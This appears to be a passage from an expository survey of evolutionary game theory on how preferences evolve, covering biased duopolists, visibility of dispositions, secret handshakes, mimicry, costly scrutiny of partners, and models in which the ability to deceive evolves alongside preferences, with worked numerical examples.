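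If each further increase in inequality bothers the proposer more, behaviour depends on the mix of games. As long as ultimatum games make up less than about 80 per cent of encounters, dictators give nothing and ultimatum proposers offer about 41 per cent. Above that point, dictators begin to give. By Güth and Napel's formula, when nine encounters in ten are ultimatum games, dictators give away about 38 per cent and proposers offer about 49 per cent. Giving that earns a dictator nothing can therefore survive if dictator games are rare enough, because the same temperament is profitable in ultimatum games.

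Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, study the same two games with agents who want to repay kind or unkind intentions. Güth and Napel report that an earlier version of that work led to broadly similar long-run predictions. They add a third game, in which a proposer and a responder can divide money at the expense of a powerless bystander. If agents can dislike being behind and being ahead to different degrees, selection makes them very sensitive to being behind and barely concerned about being ahead, and the bystander gets nothing. Selection across several games therefore still favours a departure from pure self-interest, though a fairly self-serving one.

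### Random games

*Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) reports a much wider test, using 50,000 randomly generated games. Each game had two players, two actions per player, and payoffs between 0 and 10. Some agents cared about their own payoff, some about the sum of both payoffs, some about the difference between them, and some about regret, which is the gap between what they got and the most they could have got given the opponent's action. Half of the agent types treated the opponent's two actions as equally likely. The other half made no forecast and chose the action with the best worst case.

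Against opponents who maximized their own expected payoff, agents who did the same averaged 6.63, altruists about 6.29, and competitive types between 5.93 and 6.30. Altruists and competitive types died out in the simulations. No agent could see another's preferences, so altruistic and competitive preferences lowered an agent's own payoff without changing what opponents did.

The regret types did better. Suppose one action always yields 3 and the other yields either 2 or 10. An agent with no forecast who maximizes its worst payoff takes the safe 3. An agent who minimizes its worst regret takes the gamble, because the gamble can fall short of the safe action by only 1, while the safe action can fall short of the gamble by 7. Galeazzi and Franke prove that among agents with no forecast, this regret type is the only evolutionarily stable one of the four.

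They also report that regret minimizers can invade a population of expected-payoff maximizers and the reverse, based on differences of a few thousandths of a point. This is doubtful, because the two types behave identically in every game of this kind. Suppose the first action yields a or b, depending on the opponent's action, and the second yields c or d, with a > c and d > b. The worst regret is d − b for the first action and a − c for the second, so a regret minimizer picks the first when a + b > c + d. An expected-payoff maximizer who thinks the opponent's two actions are equally likely does the same. If one action is at least as good in both cases and better in one, both types take it. The small differences must therefore be noise, perhaps from the way the simulation broke ties.

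The proof about agents without a forecast still holds. Regret helps them because it offsets the excessive caution of considering only the worst case, much as one of the barterer's biases offsets the other. But regret gives them no advantage over an agent who weighs both possibilities equally and maximizes payoff.

### The cost of a complex disposition

DiGiovanni and colleagues examine what happens when the possible types include agents who always take the same action without reasoning. In the duopoly, a firm with visible spite gains because a rational rival cuts back. A firm that always produces 4 never cuts back, so a spiteful rival cannot exploit it in this way. The researchers show that once such fixed-action types are possible, spiteful or altruistic preferences are no longer the only ones that can last.

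For example, in a population of firms with the stable degree of spite, a newcomer that always produces 4.5 does as well as the residents and can spread by chance. A population that always produces 4 can also persist, though rational profit maximizers do equally well in it. Neither population can drive out every newcomer, so neither is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense.

If rational firms must pay even a tiny amount to work out their best replies, firms that always produce 4.5 earn slightly more than the spiteful firms they imitate. But a firm that produces 3.75 can invade a population of firms that always produce 4.5, because it earns about 14.06 against them, while they earn 13.5 against each other. Only a population that always produces 4 cannot be invaded this way. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of two-player games, the only stable type under such a cost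 plays the equilibrium action of material maximizers without thinking. Firms then behave as Friedman predicted, but they follow habit instead of calculating.

When agents play several games, a second penalty can favour a general preference. A creature of habit needs a separate action for each game to do well in all of them, and DiGiovanni and colleagues penalise it for each different action it uses. A rational agent still incurs the small fixed penalty for reasoning, but it incurs the second penalty only once, because it applies a single degree of altruism or spite to every game. In the simulations, ten agents play two versions of the externality game, which has payoffs (α − by − x)x, and over thirty rounds they usually switch to whatever does best against a randomly chosen member of the population.

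When habits reduce payoffs enough, rational agents take over. They become spiteful if one of the games has strong negative effects between players, and altruistic if it has strong positive ones. When the effects are weak, they stay close to self-interest. A minority of encounters with strong effects can determine agents' preferences in all the others. When games with positive and negative effects were equally common and the effects equally strong, the population ended up mildly altruistic. When nine in ten encounters had negative effects, a shared disposition left the agents with nearly the lowest total payoff of any outcome.

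DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for each habit at roughly the lowest level that would make rational agents win, so the simulations show that preferences can evolve this way without showing that they would. The penalty was 100 to 200 times that for reasoning, which they admit may look unrealistic. It was still only around one per cent of what an agent earned from a typical game, which seems less demanding. They defend the ratio by arguing that an agent acquires a general ability to reason once but must learn and recognise the right habit for each new situation.

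Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that newcomers can invade a wasteful population by acting towards residents as the residents do, while cooperating among themselves. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such newcomers need a more complicated strategy than the residents. In a single game, even a small penalty for that complexity keeps them out of a population that always plays the maximizers' equilibrium action. DiGiovanni and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that it would also keep newcomers out of a population of spiteful reasoners who play many games.

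## How much rivals must be able to see

In the duopoly, a firm that overrates demand can gain if its rival knows about the bias, but it loses if the rival does not. Real rivals usually have partial information, perhaps from meeting the manager once, hearing a rumour, or drawing conclusions from last year's output.

### Hidden dispositions

Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, explains why a completely hidden disposition gives its holder no commitment advantage. If opponents cannot tell types apart, a vengeful agent, an optimist and an accurate maximizer all face the same mix of opponents' actions. A disposition then affects only what its holder does, so whoever acts most like a material maximizer gets the highest material payoff. Hiding everyone's type in effect reduces the game to a decision problem, to which Friedman's argument applies.

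Non-maximizing dispositions can survive when they are hidden, but they don't change the overall pattern of behaviour. Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, show that if selection acts on the material payoffs of the actions people choose, the population's aggregate play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Suppose that in a Hawk-Dove game the prize is 4, two agents who fight lose 1 each, and two who yield split the prize. If a share h of the population fights, a fighter averages 4 − 5h and a yielder 2 − 2h. These are equal when two thirds fight, and everyone then averages 2/3. The population might consist of maximizers who each fight two times in three, or of born fighters and born yielders with no maximizers, and the amount of fighting would be the same. A visible fighter, by contrast, takes the whole prize of 4 whenever he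 meets a maximizer, who yields to avoid the loss.

The argument needs a large population. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, study societies that split into subgroups to interact. They find that when types are hidden and there are many subgroups, self-interested preferences, once common, are stable in essentially any standard environment. The duopoly shows why the number of subgroups matters. A firm that secretly overrates demand by 1 produces 4.5 while its rival produces 4. It earns 15.75, less than the 16 it could have had, but its rival earns only 14. If these two firms are the whole population, selection favours the biased firm, as it favoured the vengeful player in a small group. Other pairs of accurate firms, earning 16 each, raise the average for accurate firms, and with five or more pairs in all, that average is above the biased firm's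 15.75.

In *On the Evolution of Preferences*, Gamba (2011) points out that the argument also assumes correct beliefs. In a game with several moves, players may never discover their mistakes. In her example, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If player 1 stops at once, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 stops next, they get 0 and 2 respectively. If player 1 stops at the third move, they get 3 and 1, and if nobody stops, they get 2 and 4. Altruists want the largest total, so they always continue. Selfish players who expect others to stop will stop at their first chance, so they never see what would have happened if they had continued.

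Suppose that each player is equally likely to have either role and that a share q of the population is altruistic. Altruists then average 3q and these selfish players 0.5 + q, so the altruists' share grows once it exceeds a quarter, even though nobody can recognise them. But they are only out-earning selfish players who have false beliefs. A selfish player who knew how altruists behave would continue as player 2, collect 4 from every altruist, and earn more overall than the altruists do.

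Samuelson concludes that the indirect evolutionary approach shows only that commitment can be valuable. He regards its reliance on visible preferences as its main weakness, partly because a maximizer would gain by imitating the visible signs of a profitable preference. Defenders of the approach therefore have to explain what makes preferences visible and how visible they need to be.

### A partly visible bias

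In the duopoly, we can calculate how much. Suppose that firm 1's rival is accurate and learns of firm 1's bias with probability p. Otherwise the rival assumes that firm 1 is accurate too, and produces 4. Firm 1 does not know whether the rival has found out. If firm 1 produces x, an informed rival produces 6 − x/2, so the rival's average output is 4 + 2p − px/2. Firm 1's average profit is then

(8 − 2p − (1 − p/2)x)x.

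This is highest when x = (8 − 2p)/(2 − p), and its value there is

16 + p²/(1 − p/2).

The bias that makes firm 1 want to produce this amount is p(4 − p)/(2 − p).

| Chance that the rival sees the bias | Best bias | Firm 1's output | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.13 | 5.33 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 4.11 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Some small overestimate raises profit whenever p, the chance that the rival finds out about the bias, is above zero. But the gain from the best bias shrinks roughly with the square of p. Halving p halves the benefit of any given small bias, and it also makes the best bias smaller because the cost of overproducing stays the same. At p = 0.1, the best bias adds less than 0.1% to profit, which ordinary luck would easily outweigh.

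A bias of fixed size does have a threshold. An overestimate of 3 raises the firm's average profit only if the rival finds out more than about 61 per cent of the time. At p = 0.5, it lowers that profit to about 15.5. A strong bias must therefore be much easier for rivals to see than a mild one if it is to be profitable. This calculation covers a lone biased firm among accurate ones. For whole populations, Heifetz and colleagues show in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* that their method of finding the surviving bias can be adapted to imperfect observation.

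### When any preference can enter

The models so far have compared accurate firms only with optimistic ones. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows every possible preference. Members of one large population meet in random pairs and play a game with a finite number of actions. Each player observes the opponent's preferences with probability p, independently of what the opponent observes. Otherwise the player knows only how common each preference is in the population. Both then play an equilibrium given their preferences and what they know.

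*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) restates and extends this model. A *configuration* is a mix of types together with the equilibrium they play. It is balanced if every type present earns the same average material payoff. It is stable if it is balanced and, when any rare newcomer enters, no existing type earns less than the newcomer and everyone's behaviour stays close to what it was before. Since some possible newcomer always behaves exactly like the residents and earns the same, no type can keep out all others. The theory therefore predicts which outcomes can last, but not which preferences produce them.

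Dekel and colleagues find that when everyone sees everyone's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. In a symmetric game, this means that no other strategy would give people more if they all used it. The reason is what economists call the secret handshake, which Arthur Robson described in 1990. Suppose everyone defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier. Newcomers who defect against these residents but cooperate with one another earn 1 from residents and 2 from their own kind. If they make up one per cent of the population, they average 1.01, while the residents still get 1. Unlike the hawk, these newcomers gain only because they can recognise each other.

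Cooperation can survive the arrival of a maximizer whose preferences are visible if the residents cooperate only with other cooperators. The maximizer then gets a payoff of 1 from each resident, while residents get 2 from one another. If nobody can see preferences, the maximizer gets 4 from each resident and spreads. Dekel and colleagues find that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Every strict equilibrium, where any player who switched strategy alone would do worse, is also stable.

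### Between the extremes

Dekel and colleagues show that a stable outcome in which players do not randomize must be efficient when preferences are perfectly or almost perfectly visible, and must be a Nash equilibrium when they are completely or almost completely hidden. But an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when preferences are completely hidden may become unstable if there is any chance of seeing them.

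The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how so little visibility can matter. Let the newcomers cooperate only when they recognise one of their own kind, which each does with probability p. When two of them meet, both cooperate with probability p², exactly one cooperates with probability 2p(1 − p), and otherwise both defect. Each averages

2p² + 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − p².

This is more than 1 for every p above zero, and is 1.19 at p = 0.1. The newcomers never cooperate with a resident, so they lose nothing even if they rarely recognise one another. Tu and Juang also give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable at any positive p.

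The handshake works at low p because a lone cooperator gives up only 1, while the other player gets 3. It would fail at low p if cooperating alone were more wasteful. For example, if a lone cooperator got −2 and a lone defector 2.5, two newcomers who met would average 1 − 1.5p + 2.5p², which exceeds 1 only if p is above 0.6.

With the original payoffs, mutual cooperation is also unstable unless visibility is fairly high. A maximizer who enters a population of cooperators gets 4 from those who don't recognize him and at least 1 from those who do. He averages at least 4 − 3p, which is more than the residents' 2 if p is below 2/3. So for any p between 0 and 2/3, newcomers can disrupt both mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and no outcome is stable unless players randomize. The population might settle on some mixture or keep changing. A stability test cannot show which, and this is one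 reason Heifetz and colleagues track how the distribution of preferences changes over time.

In Dekel and colleagues' model, a player either sees the opponent's preferences perfectly or sees nothing. Pardo (2017), in *A Note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, considers signals that can be wrong. He shows that if a signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, however often players receive it. Seeing an opponent's preferences rarely but with certainty therefore does more to upset an equilibrium than constantly receiving signals that carry almost no information.

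A false sighting harms a newcomer who acts on it, because the newcomer then cooperates with a defector. Suppose, for example, that a player receives a signal in every encounter, and that a false signal shows the type of someone picked at random from the population. When there are few newcomers, they rarely see a signal of their own type, but when they do, it may well be false. With the original payoffs, the handshake no longer gives newcomers an advantage if fewer than about 38 per cent of signals are true.

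Opponents may also come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. A newcomer among the buyers can then coordinate only with newcomers among the sellers, and a change that benefits one side may do nothing for the other. Tu and Juang find that almost perfect visibility guarantees less in this setting than in a single population. When nobody randomizes, a stable outcome still can't be improved for everyone, but it may be possible to improve it for some people without harming anyone.

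### Which newcomers are possible

Two results on visible preferences are compatible because they allow different sets of preferences. Dekel and colleagues allow every preference and find that only efficient outcomes last under full visibility. Heifetz and colleagues consider one given family of biases at a time and prove that some visible bias benefits its holder in almost every game. The outcome can then be inefficient, since two biased duopolists earn less than two accurate ones.

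In the duopoly, selection among optimists and pessimists leads each firm to produce 4.8. A firm that also produces 4.8 against these optimists, but only 3 against its own kind, would spread, because it earns 11.52 against the optimists, as they do against each other, and 18 against its own kind. Such firms could invade a population of accurate firms in the same way by producing 4 against them. No fixed error about demand could make a firm behave like this, so it does not belong to the family of optimists and pessimists that the theorem considers.

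Which result applies depends on what kinds of newcomers can appear. A mutually harmful bias can last if managers differ only in temperament, but it is much less secure if they can also recognise one another and adapt their conduct to the person they face. The most flexible newcomers may be the least likely to appear, and even a small penalty for complexity can keep them out, as DiGiovanni and colleagues found for a population that always plays the maximizers' equilibrium. Neither result saves Friedman's argument, because when types are visible in the duopoly, both simple optimists and firms with a secret handshake defeat accurate maximizers.

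### When like meets like

Samuelson's argument assumes that all types face the same mix of opponents' actions. This assumption can fail even when nobody can see anyone else's type, if people tend to meet others of their own type. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, study how preferences evolve under this *assortative* matching when types are hidden.

They measure the tendency to meet one's own type by an index σ, which is the probability of meeting a given type if you belong to it minus the probability if you do not, in the limit where one of the two types is very rare. At σ = 0 people meet at random, and at σ = 1 they meet only their own type. Samuelson works out the index for siblings who each copy a trait from one parent or the other with equal probability. If a share s of the population has the trait, the sibling of someone with it also has it with probability 1/2 + s/2, while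 the sibling of someone without it has it with probability s/2. The difference is 1/2, so σ = 1/2 for siblings.

The preference that evolves belongs to a type whom Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis*. Such a person chooses x to maximize

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where y is the other person's action and κ is a degree of morality between 0 and 1. The first part is the person's own material payoff. The second is what the person would get if the other person did the same, so it captures Kant's idea of acting as you would want everyone to act. A person with κ = 0 is the self-interested maximizer of economics textbooks. Alger and Weibull prove, under some technical conditions, that the stable degree of morality equals σ.

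In the proof, a rare newcomer does x while the residents do y. The newcomer meets its own kind with probability σ, so its average payoff is (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x). Residents with κ = σ already choose the action that maximizes this expression, so no newcomer can earn more by choosing a different one.

Suppose that σ is 0.25 in the duopoly, where accurate resident firms produce 4 and earn 16. A few newcomers always produce 3.6. They earn only 15.84 against the residents but 17.28 against each other, and since a quarter of their meetings are with each other, they average 16.2. If matching were random, they would earn less than the residents and disappear. The stable output at σ = 0.25 is about 3.69, at which each firm earns about 17.04. Firms with hidden morality therefore earn more than accurate firms, unlike the visibly optimistic firms, which earned less.

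The newcomers in the example earn more because they meet restrained opponents more often than the residents do. Commitment does not contribute to their advantage, because no opponent responds to the moral person's disposition.

How much this matters outside the model depends on the size of σ. Alger and Weibull argue that some assortment is common, because people deal with relatives, neighbours, former schoolmates and others who share their culture or religion. They add that *homo moralis* fits behaviour in the laboratory, where people give money away in dictator games and contribute more to public goods than self-interest would suggest. Samuelson is more cautious. He notes that relatedness explains kindness between relatives, but the puzzle is kindness between unrelated people. A small σ may also change nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a rare cooperator among defectors earns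 2σ on average, so cooperation can spread only if σ is above one half.

### Choosing partners

Alger and Weibull take the index as given, but people often choose whom they deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) models that choice. A pairing lasts only if no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. In this model, pure selfishness can fail because selfish pairs may get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium, and caring only about the pair's total payoff can fail because it leaves people open to exploitation.

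Suppose a joint task has a good role worth 8 and a bad role worth 2. People who care only about the total are satisfied with 10 however the pair divides it. They might pair up with selfish partners and take the bad role every time, with no reason to leave. Wang and Wu describe a type that avoids this by putting efficiency first and its own payoff second. Two such people stuck in the bad role can leave their partners, pair up and toss a coin for the good role, which gives them 5 each on average.

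This works if people can recognise each other's preferences. If they cannot, the person who proposes the coin toss may be someone who will not honour it, and staying with 2 may be safer. Wang and Wu find that this type can then fall behind.

A different type keeps its advantage even when preferences are private. Wang and Wu call it *parochial* because its members get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind. Among themselves, they aim for the largest total payoff. A parochial person paired with another type loses nothing by leaving, even if the next partner might be an impostor, because they get no satisfaction from the current pairing. Wang and Wu assume that people carry visible labels and know what mix of types each label stands for. They show that in any stable outcome people pair only with others who share their label, and those whose label may include parochial people play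 efficiently. Parochial people therefore earn at least as much on average as any competing type.

The model doesn't require people to see each other's preferences directly, but it rests on the strong assumptions that they know exactly how labels relate to types and can find new partners without any loss. Partner choice is also of little use to two firms in the same market, because neither can leave the other for a more restrained competitor. A firm that hopes to gain from its temperament therefore still needs its rival to notice that temperament.

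## Faking an advantageous disposition and the cost of detecting it

A rival notices a temperament only through outward signs, such as a manager's boasts or a flash of anger. Some agents may produce these signs without having the temperament. Such a *mimic* can do better than the agents it imitates. In the duopoly, a firm that visibly overrates demand by 3 earns 18. A firm that only pretends to overrate demand also gets its rival to cut output to 3, but it then produces 4.5, the most profitable response to that cut given actual demand, and earns 20.25.

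Rivals will learn that some of the signs are false. Suppose that a share g of the firms showing the sign have the bias, and that an accurate rival knows g but cannot tell which firms they are. In equilibrium, the rival produces 4 − g. A biased firm then earns 13.75 + 4g + g²/4, while a mimic earns 16 + 4g + g²/4. The mimic always earns 2.25 more, so mimics keep spreading at the expense of the firms they imitate. Once fewer than about 54 per cent of the signs are genuine, biased firms earn less than the 16 they would get by being accurate and showing no sign. As g approaches zero, the rival's output returns to 4 and showing the sign no longer raises a firm's profit.

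The bias could still survive if the sign cost a mimic over 2.25 more than it cost a biased firm, or if rivals could afford to tell the two apart.

### The secret handshake and its imitators

Mimics do no harm in some games. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) considers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some of which give higher payoffs than others. For example, two people might earn 3 each if both use a new method, 1 each if both use an old one, and nothing if their methods differ. A population can get stuck with the old method because a lone user of the new one earns nothing. Robson's secret handshake lets newcomers who share a signal use the new method with one another and the old one with everyone else. Someone who copies the signal has no reason to cheat, because the best reply to someone using the new method is to use it too.

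In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mimic has a reason to cheat. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0. Signallers who cooperate only with one another can spread through a population of defectors. But a mimic who gives the signal and then defects gets 6 from every honest signaller and 2 from everyone else, which is more than any other type gets on average. Compared with a defector who never signals, an honest signaller gets 2 more when it meets another honest signaller and 2 less when it meets a mimic. Once mimics outnumber honest signallers, the honest ones do worse than defectors who never signal. They dwindle until hardly anyone cooperates and the signal no longer indicates cooperation. Cooperators who use a different signal can then spread.

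Robson and Larry Samuelson applied this reasoning to emotions in 2011, in a passage quoted in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019). Economists usually assume that others can see our preferences because our faces reveal them. Robson and Samuelson object that evolution shapes not only emotions but also facial expressions and how reliably they accompany the emotions. Animals mimic one another, and some people get by through misleading others about their feelings and intentions. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) summarises the argument as saying that successful signals attract mimics, who make the signals less informative, and that this may produce an ongoing cycle of new signals and new mimics.

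Such a cycle need not eliminate cooperation. Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), in *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, studied a repeated version of the game in which mutants can send a costly signal before each round. They found that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time as mutations become very rare, and simulations with more frequent mutations gave similar results. Surprisingly, a higher payoff to lone defectors sometimes increased cooperation. However, that fraction could be small, and cooperation that comes and goes is very different from the settled moral character that the theory was meant to explain.

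### Paying to look more closely

Some signs of a conscience may be hard to produce at will. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of a blush, which can expose a lie and embarrass the liar. But being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. People have only imperfect signs like this to judge who has a conscience, and Frank recognised that selfish people would imitate them. Cooperators may therefore have to spend time or money examining the people they deal with.

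Suppose that scrutiny costs 1 and always reveals a person's type. With the payoffs above, a cooperator who scrutinizes people can pair with another cooperator and earn 4 − 1 = 3. One who accepts partners at random earns 4s on average, where s is the share of cooperators in the population. Scrutiny is therefore worthwhile if s is below 75 per cent. While cooperators scrutinize, defectors have to pair with one another and earn only 2, so the cooperators' share grows. Above 75 per cent, cooperators stop scrutinizing. Defectors then earn 2 + 4s on average, which is more than cooperators earn, so the cooperators' share shrinks. The population settles at around 75 per cent cooperators.

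At that point, a cooperator earns about 3 whether or not she scrutinizes. Defectors earn 2 when cooperators scrutinize and about 5 when they don't. The shares stay level over time only if cooperators scrutinize about two thirds of the time, which brings the defectors' average to 3 as well. Everyone would earn 4 if there were no defectors.

*Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of a teaching manual for Frank's economics textbook, works through the same model with higher payoffs. Mutual cooperation pays 6, mutual defection 4, a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector 8, and the cooperators' share settles at five sixths. If mutual defection paid 5.5, cooperators would die out, because they have only 5 left after paying for scrutiny. As long as cooperators who pay for scrutiny still earn more than they would from mutual defection, and a lone cooperator gets 0, the long-run share of defectors is the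 cost of scrutiny divided by the payoff from mutual cooperation. The lone defector's payoff does not affect this share, because raising it only makes cooperators scrutinize more often. Lowering the cost of scrutiny reduces the share of defectors but never to zero, because cooperators would stop paying for scrutiny if there were no defectors.

In the model, a cooperator pays a single fee to find another cooperator, however rare cooperators are. Suppose instead that examining each person costs 0.5, and that a cooperator examines people at random until she finds another cooperator. If one person in ten is a cooperator, this takes ten examinations on average and costs 5, which is more than cooperation is worth. Cooperators now earn more than defectors only if they already make up over a quarter of the population. Above that level their share grows to about 85 per cent, and below it they die out.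 Scrutiny may therefore preserve cooperation where it is already common without explaining how it began.

Trust games, in which only one side is at risk, raise the same difficulty. Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt, later with Bezalel Peleg, studied costly detection in these games. Suppose an investor can either keep 3 or hand it to a partner, in which case it becomes 6. A trustworthy partner returns 4 and keeps 2, while an untrustworthy one keeps everything. The investor can pay 0.3 to find out whether the partner is trustworthy. If a share s of partners are trustworthy, the investor averages 4s by trusting blindly, 3 by refusing, and 2.7 + s by inspecting first.

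Inspection is an investor's best choice if between 30 and 90 per cent of partners are trustworthy. In that range trustworthy partners earn 2 and untrustworthy ones earn nothing, so trustworthiness spreads. Above 90 per cent, investors trust without inspecting, and untrustworthy partners earn 6 while trustworthy ones earn 2, until the trustworthy share falls back to 90 per cent. Below 30 per cent, inspection isn't worth paying for, so investors hand over no money and both kinds of partner earn nothing. Selection then doesn't act on trustworthiness, and only chance could raise its share. If inspection costs more than 0.75, it is never the best choice, and untrustworthy partners spread until investors stop trusting anyone.

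### Signs that cost the mimic more

Honest agents could do without detecting mimics if the sign were too hard to fake. Ed Hopkins's 2014 model takes this approach. As Ao and Wu describe it, altruistic behaviour is the costly signal and gives the altruist better chances of finding partners. According to Heller and Mohlin, Hopkins also explains why this signal may be especially valuable to people with a theory of mind, the ability to attribute stable preferences to others.

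A mimic often gains more from being trusted than an honest person does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a mimic who passes for a cooperator gets 6 instead of 2, while a real cooperator who is believed gets 4 instead of 2. Suppose that people must make a public gift before others will accept them as cooperators. To deter mimics, the gift must reduce the giver's payoff by at least 4, which is twice what a real cooperator gains from being believed. She may be happy to give it anyway because she cares about the recipient, but selection acts on her material loss. This kind of altruism can therefore spread only where good partners are worth more to an altruist than to an impostor, or where the altruist loses less materially from the act than an impostor would.

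Long relationships may sometimes meet this condition. *Explaining Tastes* suggests the example of religious congregations, whose members produce fellowship, worship and service projects together. Selfish people are less inclined to take part, and keeping up a pretence every week is hard, so an impostor who can manage one convincing gesture may still give up after a year. The example is a suggestion for classroom discussion rather than evidence.

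Nobody can fake a sign that takes away the power to defect, because a selfish person can copy it only by accepting the same restriction. Ao and Wu study people who can choose an AI agent that is unable to defect on their behalf, and they note that the same logic applies to any visible commitment device that restricts its user but not the other party. But such a device doesn't protect its user from selfish people who remain free to defect. In the example above, they get 6 and someone bound to cooperate gets 0.

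In Ao and Wu's basic model, selfish people earn more, and the share of people who would cooperate if they expected cooperation falls until nobody chooses to be bound. If people can refuse to deal with anyone who is not bound, there is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses to be bound and both types earn the same. A sign that cannot be faked may therefore still harm the person who shows it, unless she can also refuse to deal with people who do not show it.

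### When the ability to deceive evolves too

All these models fix in advance how easily agents can detect one another's preferences. Heller and Mohlin let this evolve together with preferences. Each agent has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. The lowest level carries no fitness penalty, and each higher level carries a larger one. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses the best reply to that false belief. Without deception, both agents see each other's preferences perfectly and play a Nash equilibrium.

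Heller and Mohlin call an outcome efficient if it gives the two players the largest possible total material payoff, before any deduction for sophistication. Stability again means that no small group of newcomers can get a higher payoff than the residents. In most games, their theorems rule out a stable population of successful liars, even when deception is easy and powerful.

The first theorem shows that, in a stable population, the most sophisticated agents must play efficiently when they meet others of their own type. Otherwise, equally sophisticated newcomers could invade with Robson's handshake. The theorem also shows that the most sophisticated agents get the highest material payoff they can from anyone they deceive, and that less sophisticated agents never earn more than the efficient payoff against them.

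The second theorem covers games in which no two outcomes give the same payoff or the same total. In these games, everyone in a stable population plays efficiently with everyone else. The handshake argument shows that each type must play efficiently with its own kind. If two types played inefficiently with each other, whichever became slightly more common would meet its own kind more often and become more common still, so the mixture could not last. Once everyone takes the same action, sophistication has drawbacks but no benefit, so only the lowest level survives.

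Whether such a population can exist depends on how expensive deception is. Let k(n) be the cost of level n and q(n) the chance that an agent at that level deceives someone at the lowest level. The effective cost of deception is

c = the smallest value of k(n)/q(n) among all levels above the lowest.

An efficient action is stable if and only if no player can gain more than c by departing from it while the other player sticks to it. This holds for games with a punishment action, which keeps the other player below the efficient payoff whatever that player does. Examples are defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and flooding the market in a duopoly.

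With the payoffs above, a person who defects against a cooperator gains 2. Suppose only one higher level is worth considering, and a person at that level deceives cooperators half the time. If reaching that level costs 0.5, c is 1. A deceiver averages 5 from the game and keeps 4.5, more than the 4 that cooperators earn, so cooperation is unstable. If it costs 1.2, c is 2.4 and the deceiver keeps only 3.8, so cooperation can last. In the duopoly, two firms that each produce 3 earn 18 apiece, and a firm that cheats by producing 4.5 gains 2.25. Restraint can therefore last if c is at least 2.25.

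When deception reduces fitness by less than this, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture, but have not proved, that the population would cycle endlessly between periods in which nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and periods in which people of different levels coexist and behave inefficiently. This would resemble the chase between signals and mimics.

Deception can persist in games with exact ties, such as rock-paper-scissors, where one player's win is always the other's loss. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Having the second level of deceptive skill reduces a player's payoff by 1 but lets them always deceive players at the first level. Having the third reduces it by more than 2. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, almost everyone in a stable population is at the second level. These players mostly meet one another and average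 about 0 from their games, before the reduction. Anyone at the first level avoids the reduction but loses nearly every game. Everyone therefore ends up with close to −1, whereas a population of only first-level players would average 0.

Heller and Mohlin's model makes deception very powerful, since victims believe whatever they hear and cannot learn from past lies. Heller and Mohlin expect the efficient populations to remain stable if deception is weaker. Their other strong assumption, that agents at the same level of sophistication always see each other's preferences, matters more because it means a mimic can only fool someone less sophisticated.

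They relax this assumption by letting each agent see the other's preferences with probability p when there is no deception. For any p below 1, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then unstable, however costly deception is. Cooperation in the basic model depends on residents who refuse to cooperate with anyone who has even a slight tendency to defect, because more tolerant residents would leave room for newcomers who defect occasionally. If residents cannot always see a partner's preferences, a few defectors make every unidentified partner slightly risky, so these strict residents would stop cooperating with all unidentified partners. Efficient outcomes that are already Nash equilibria don't need this protection and remain stable at any p.

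### How well people recognise cooperators

People don't detect types perfectly, so their degree of accuracy matters. Suppose everyone judges a partner's type correctly with probability a, whichever type the partner is. Cooperators cooperate with those they judge to be cooperators and defect against the rest, while defectors always defect. Nobody can choose a partner. With the same payoffs as before, cooperators earn more than defectors if their share of the population exceeds (1 − a)/(2a − 1).

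| Accuracy of judgement | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | No share is enough |
| 70% | 75% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 12.5% |

People could be right 60 per cent of the time, clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, and selection would still favour defectors in every possible mixture. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If three quarters of people cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation is right 75 per cent of the time without being able to tell cooperators from defectors.

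According to *Altruists with Green Beards* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005), experiments have found that people who can make promises face to face predict their partners' choices in a later Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance. Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published a well-known study of this kind in 1993. Some researchers took such findings as support for a "green beard" theory of human cooperation. In biology, a green beard is any visible mark that goes with a cooperative disposition, so that its bearers can cooperate with one another and avoid exploitation.

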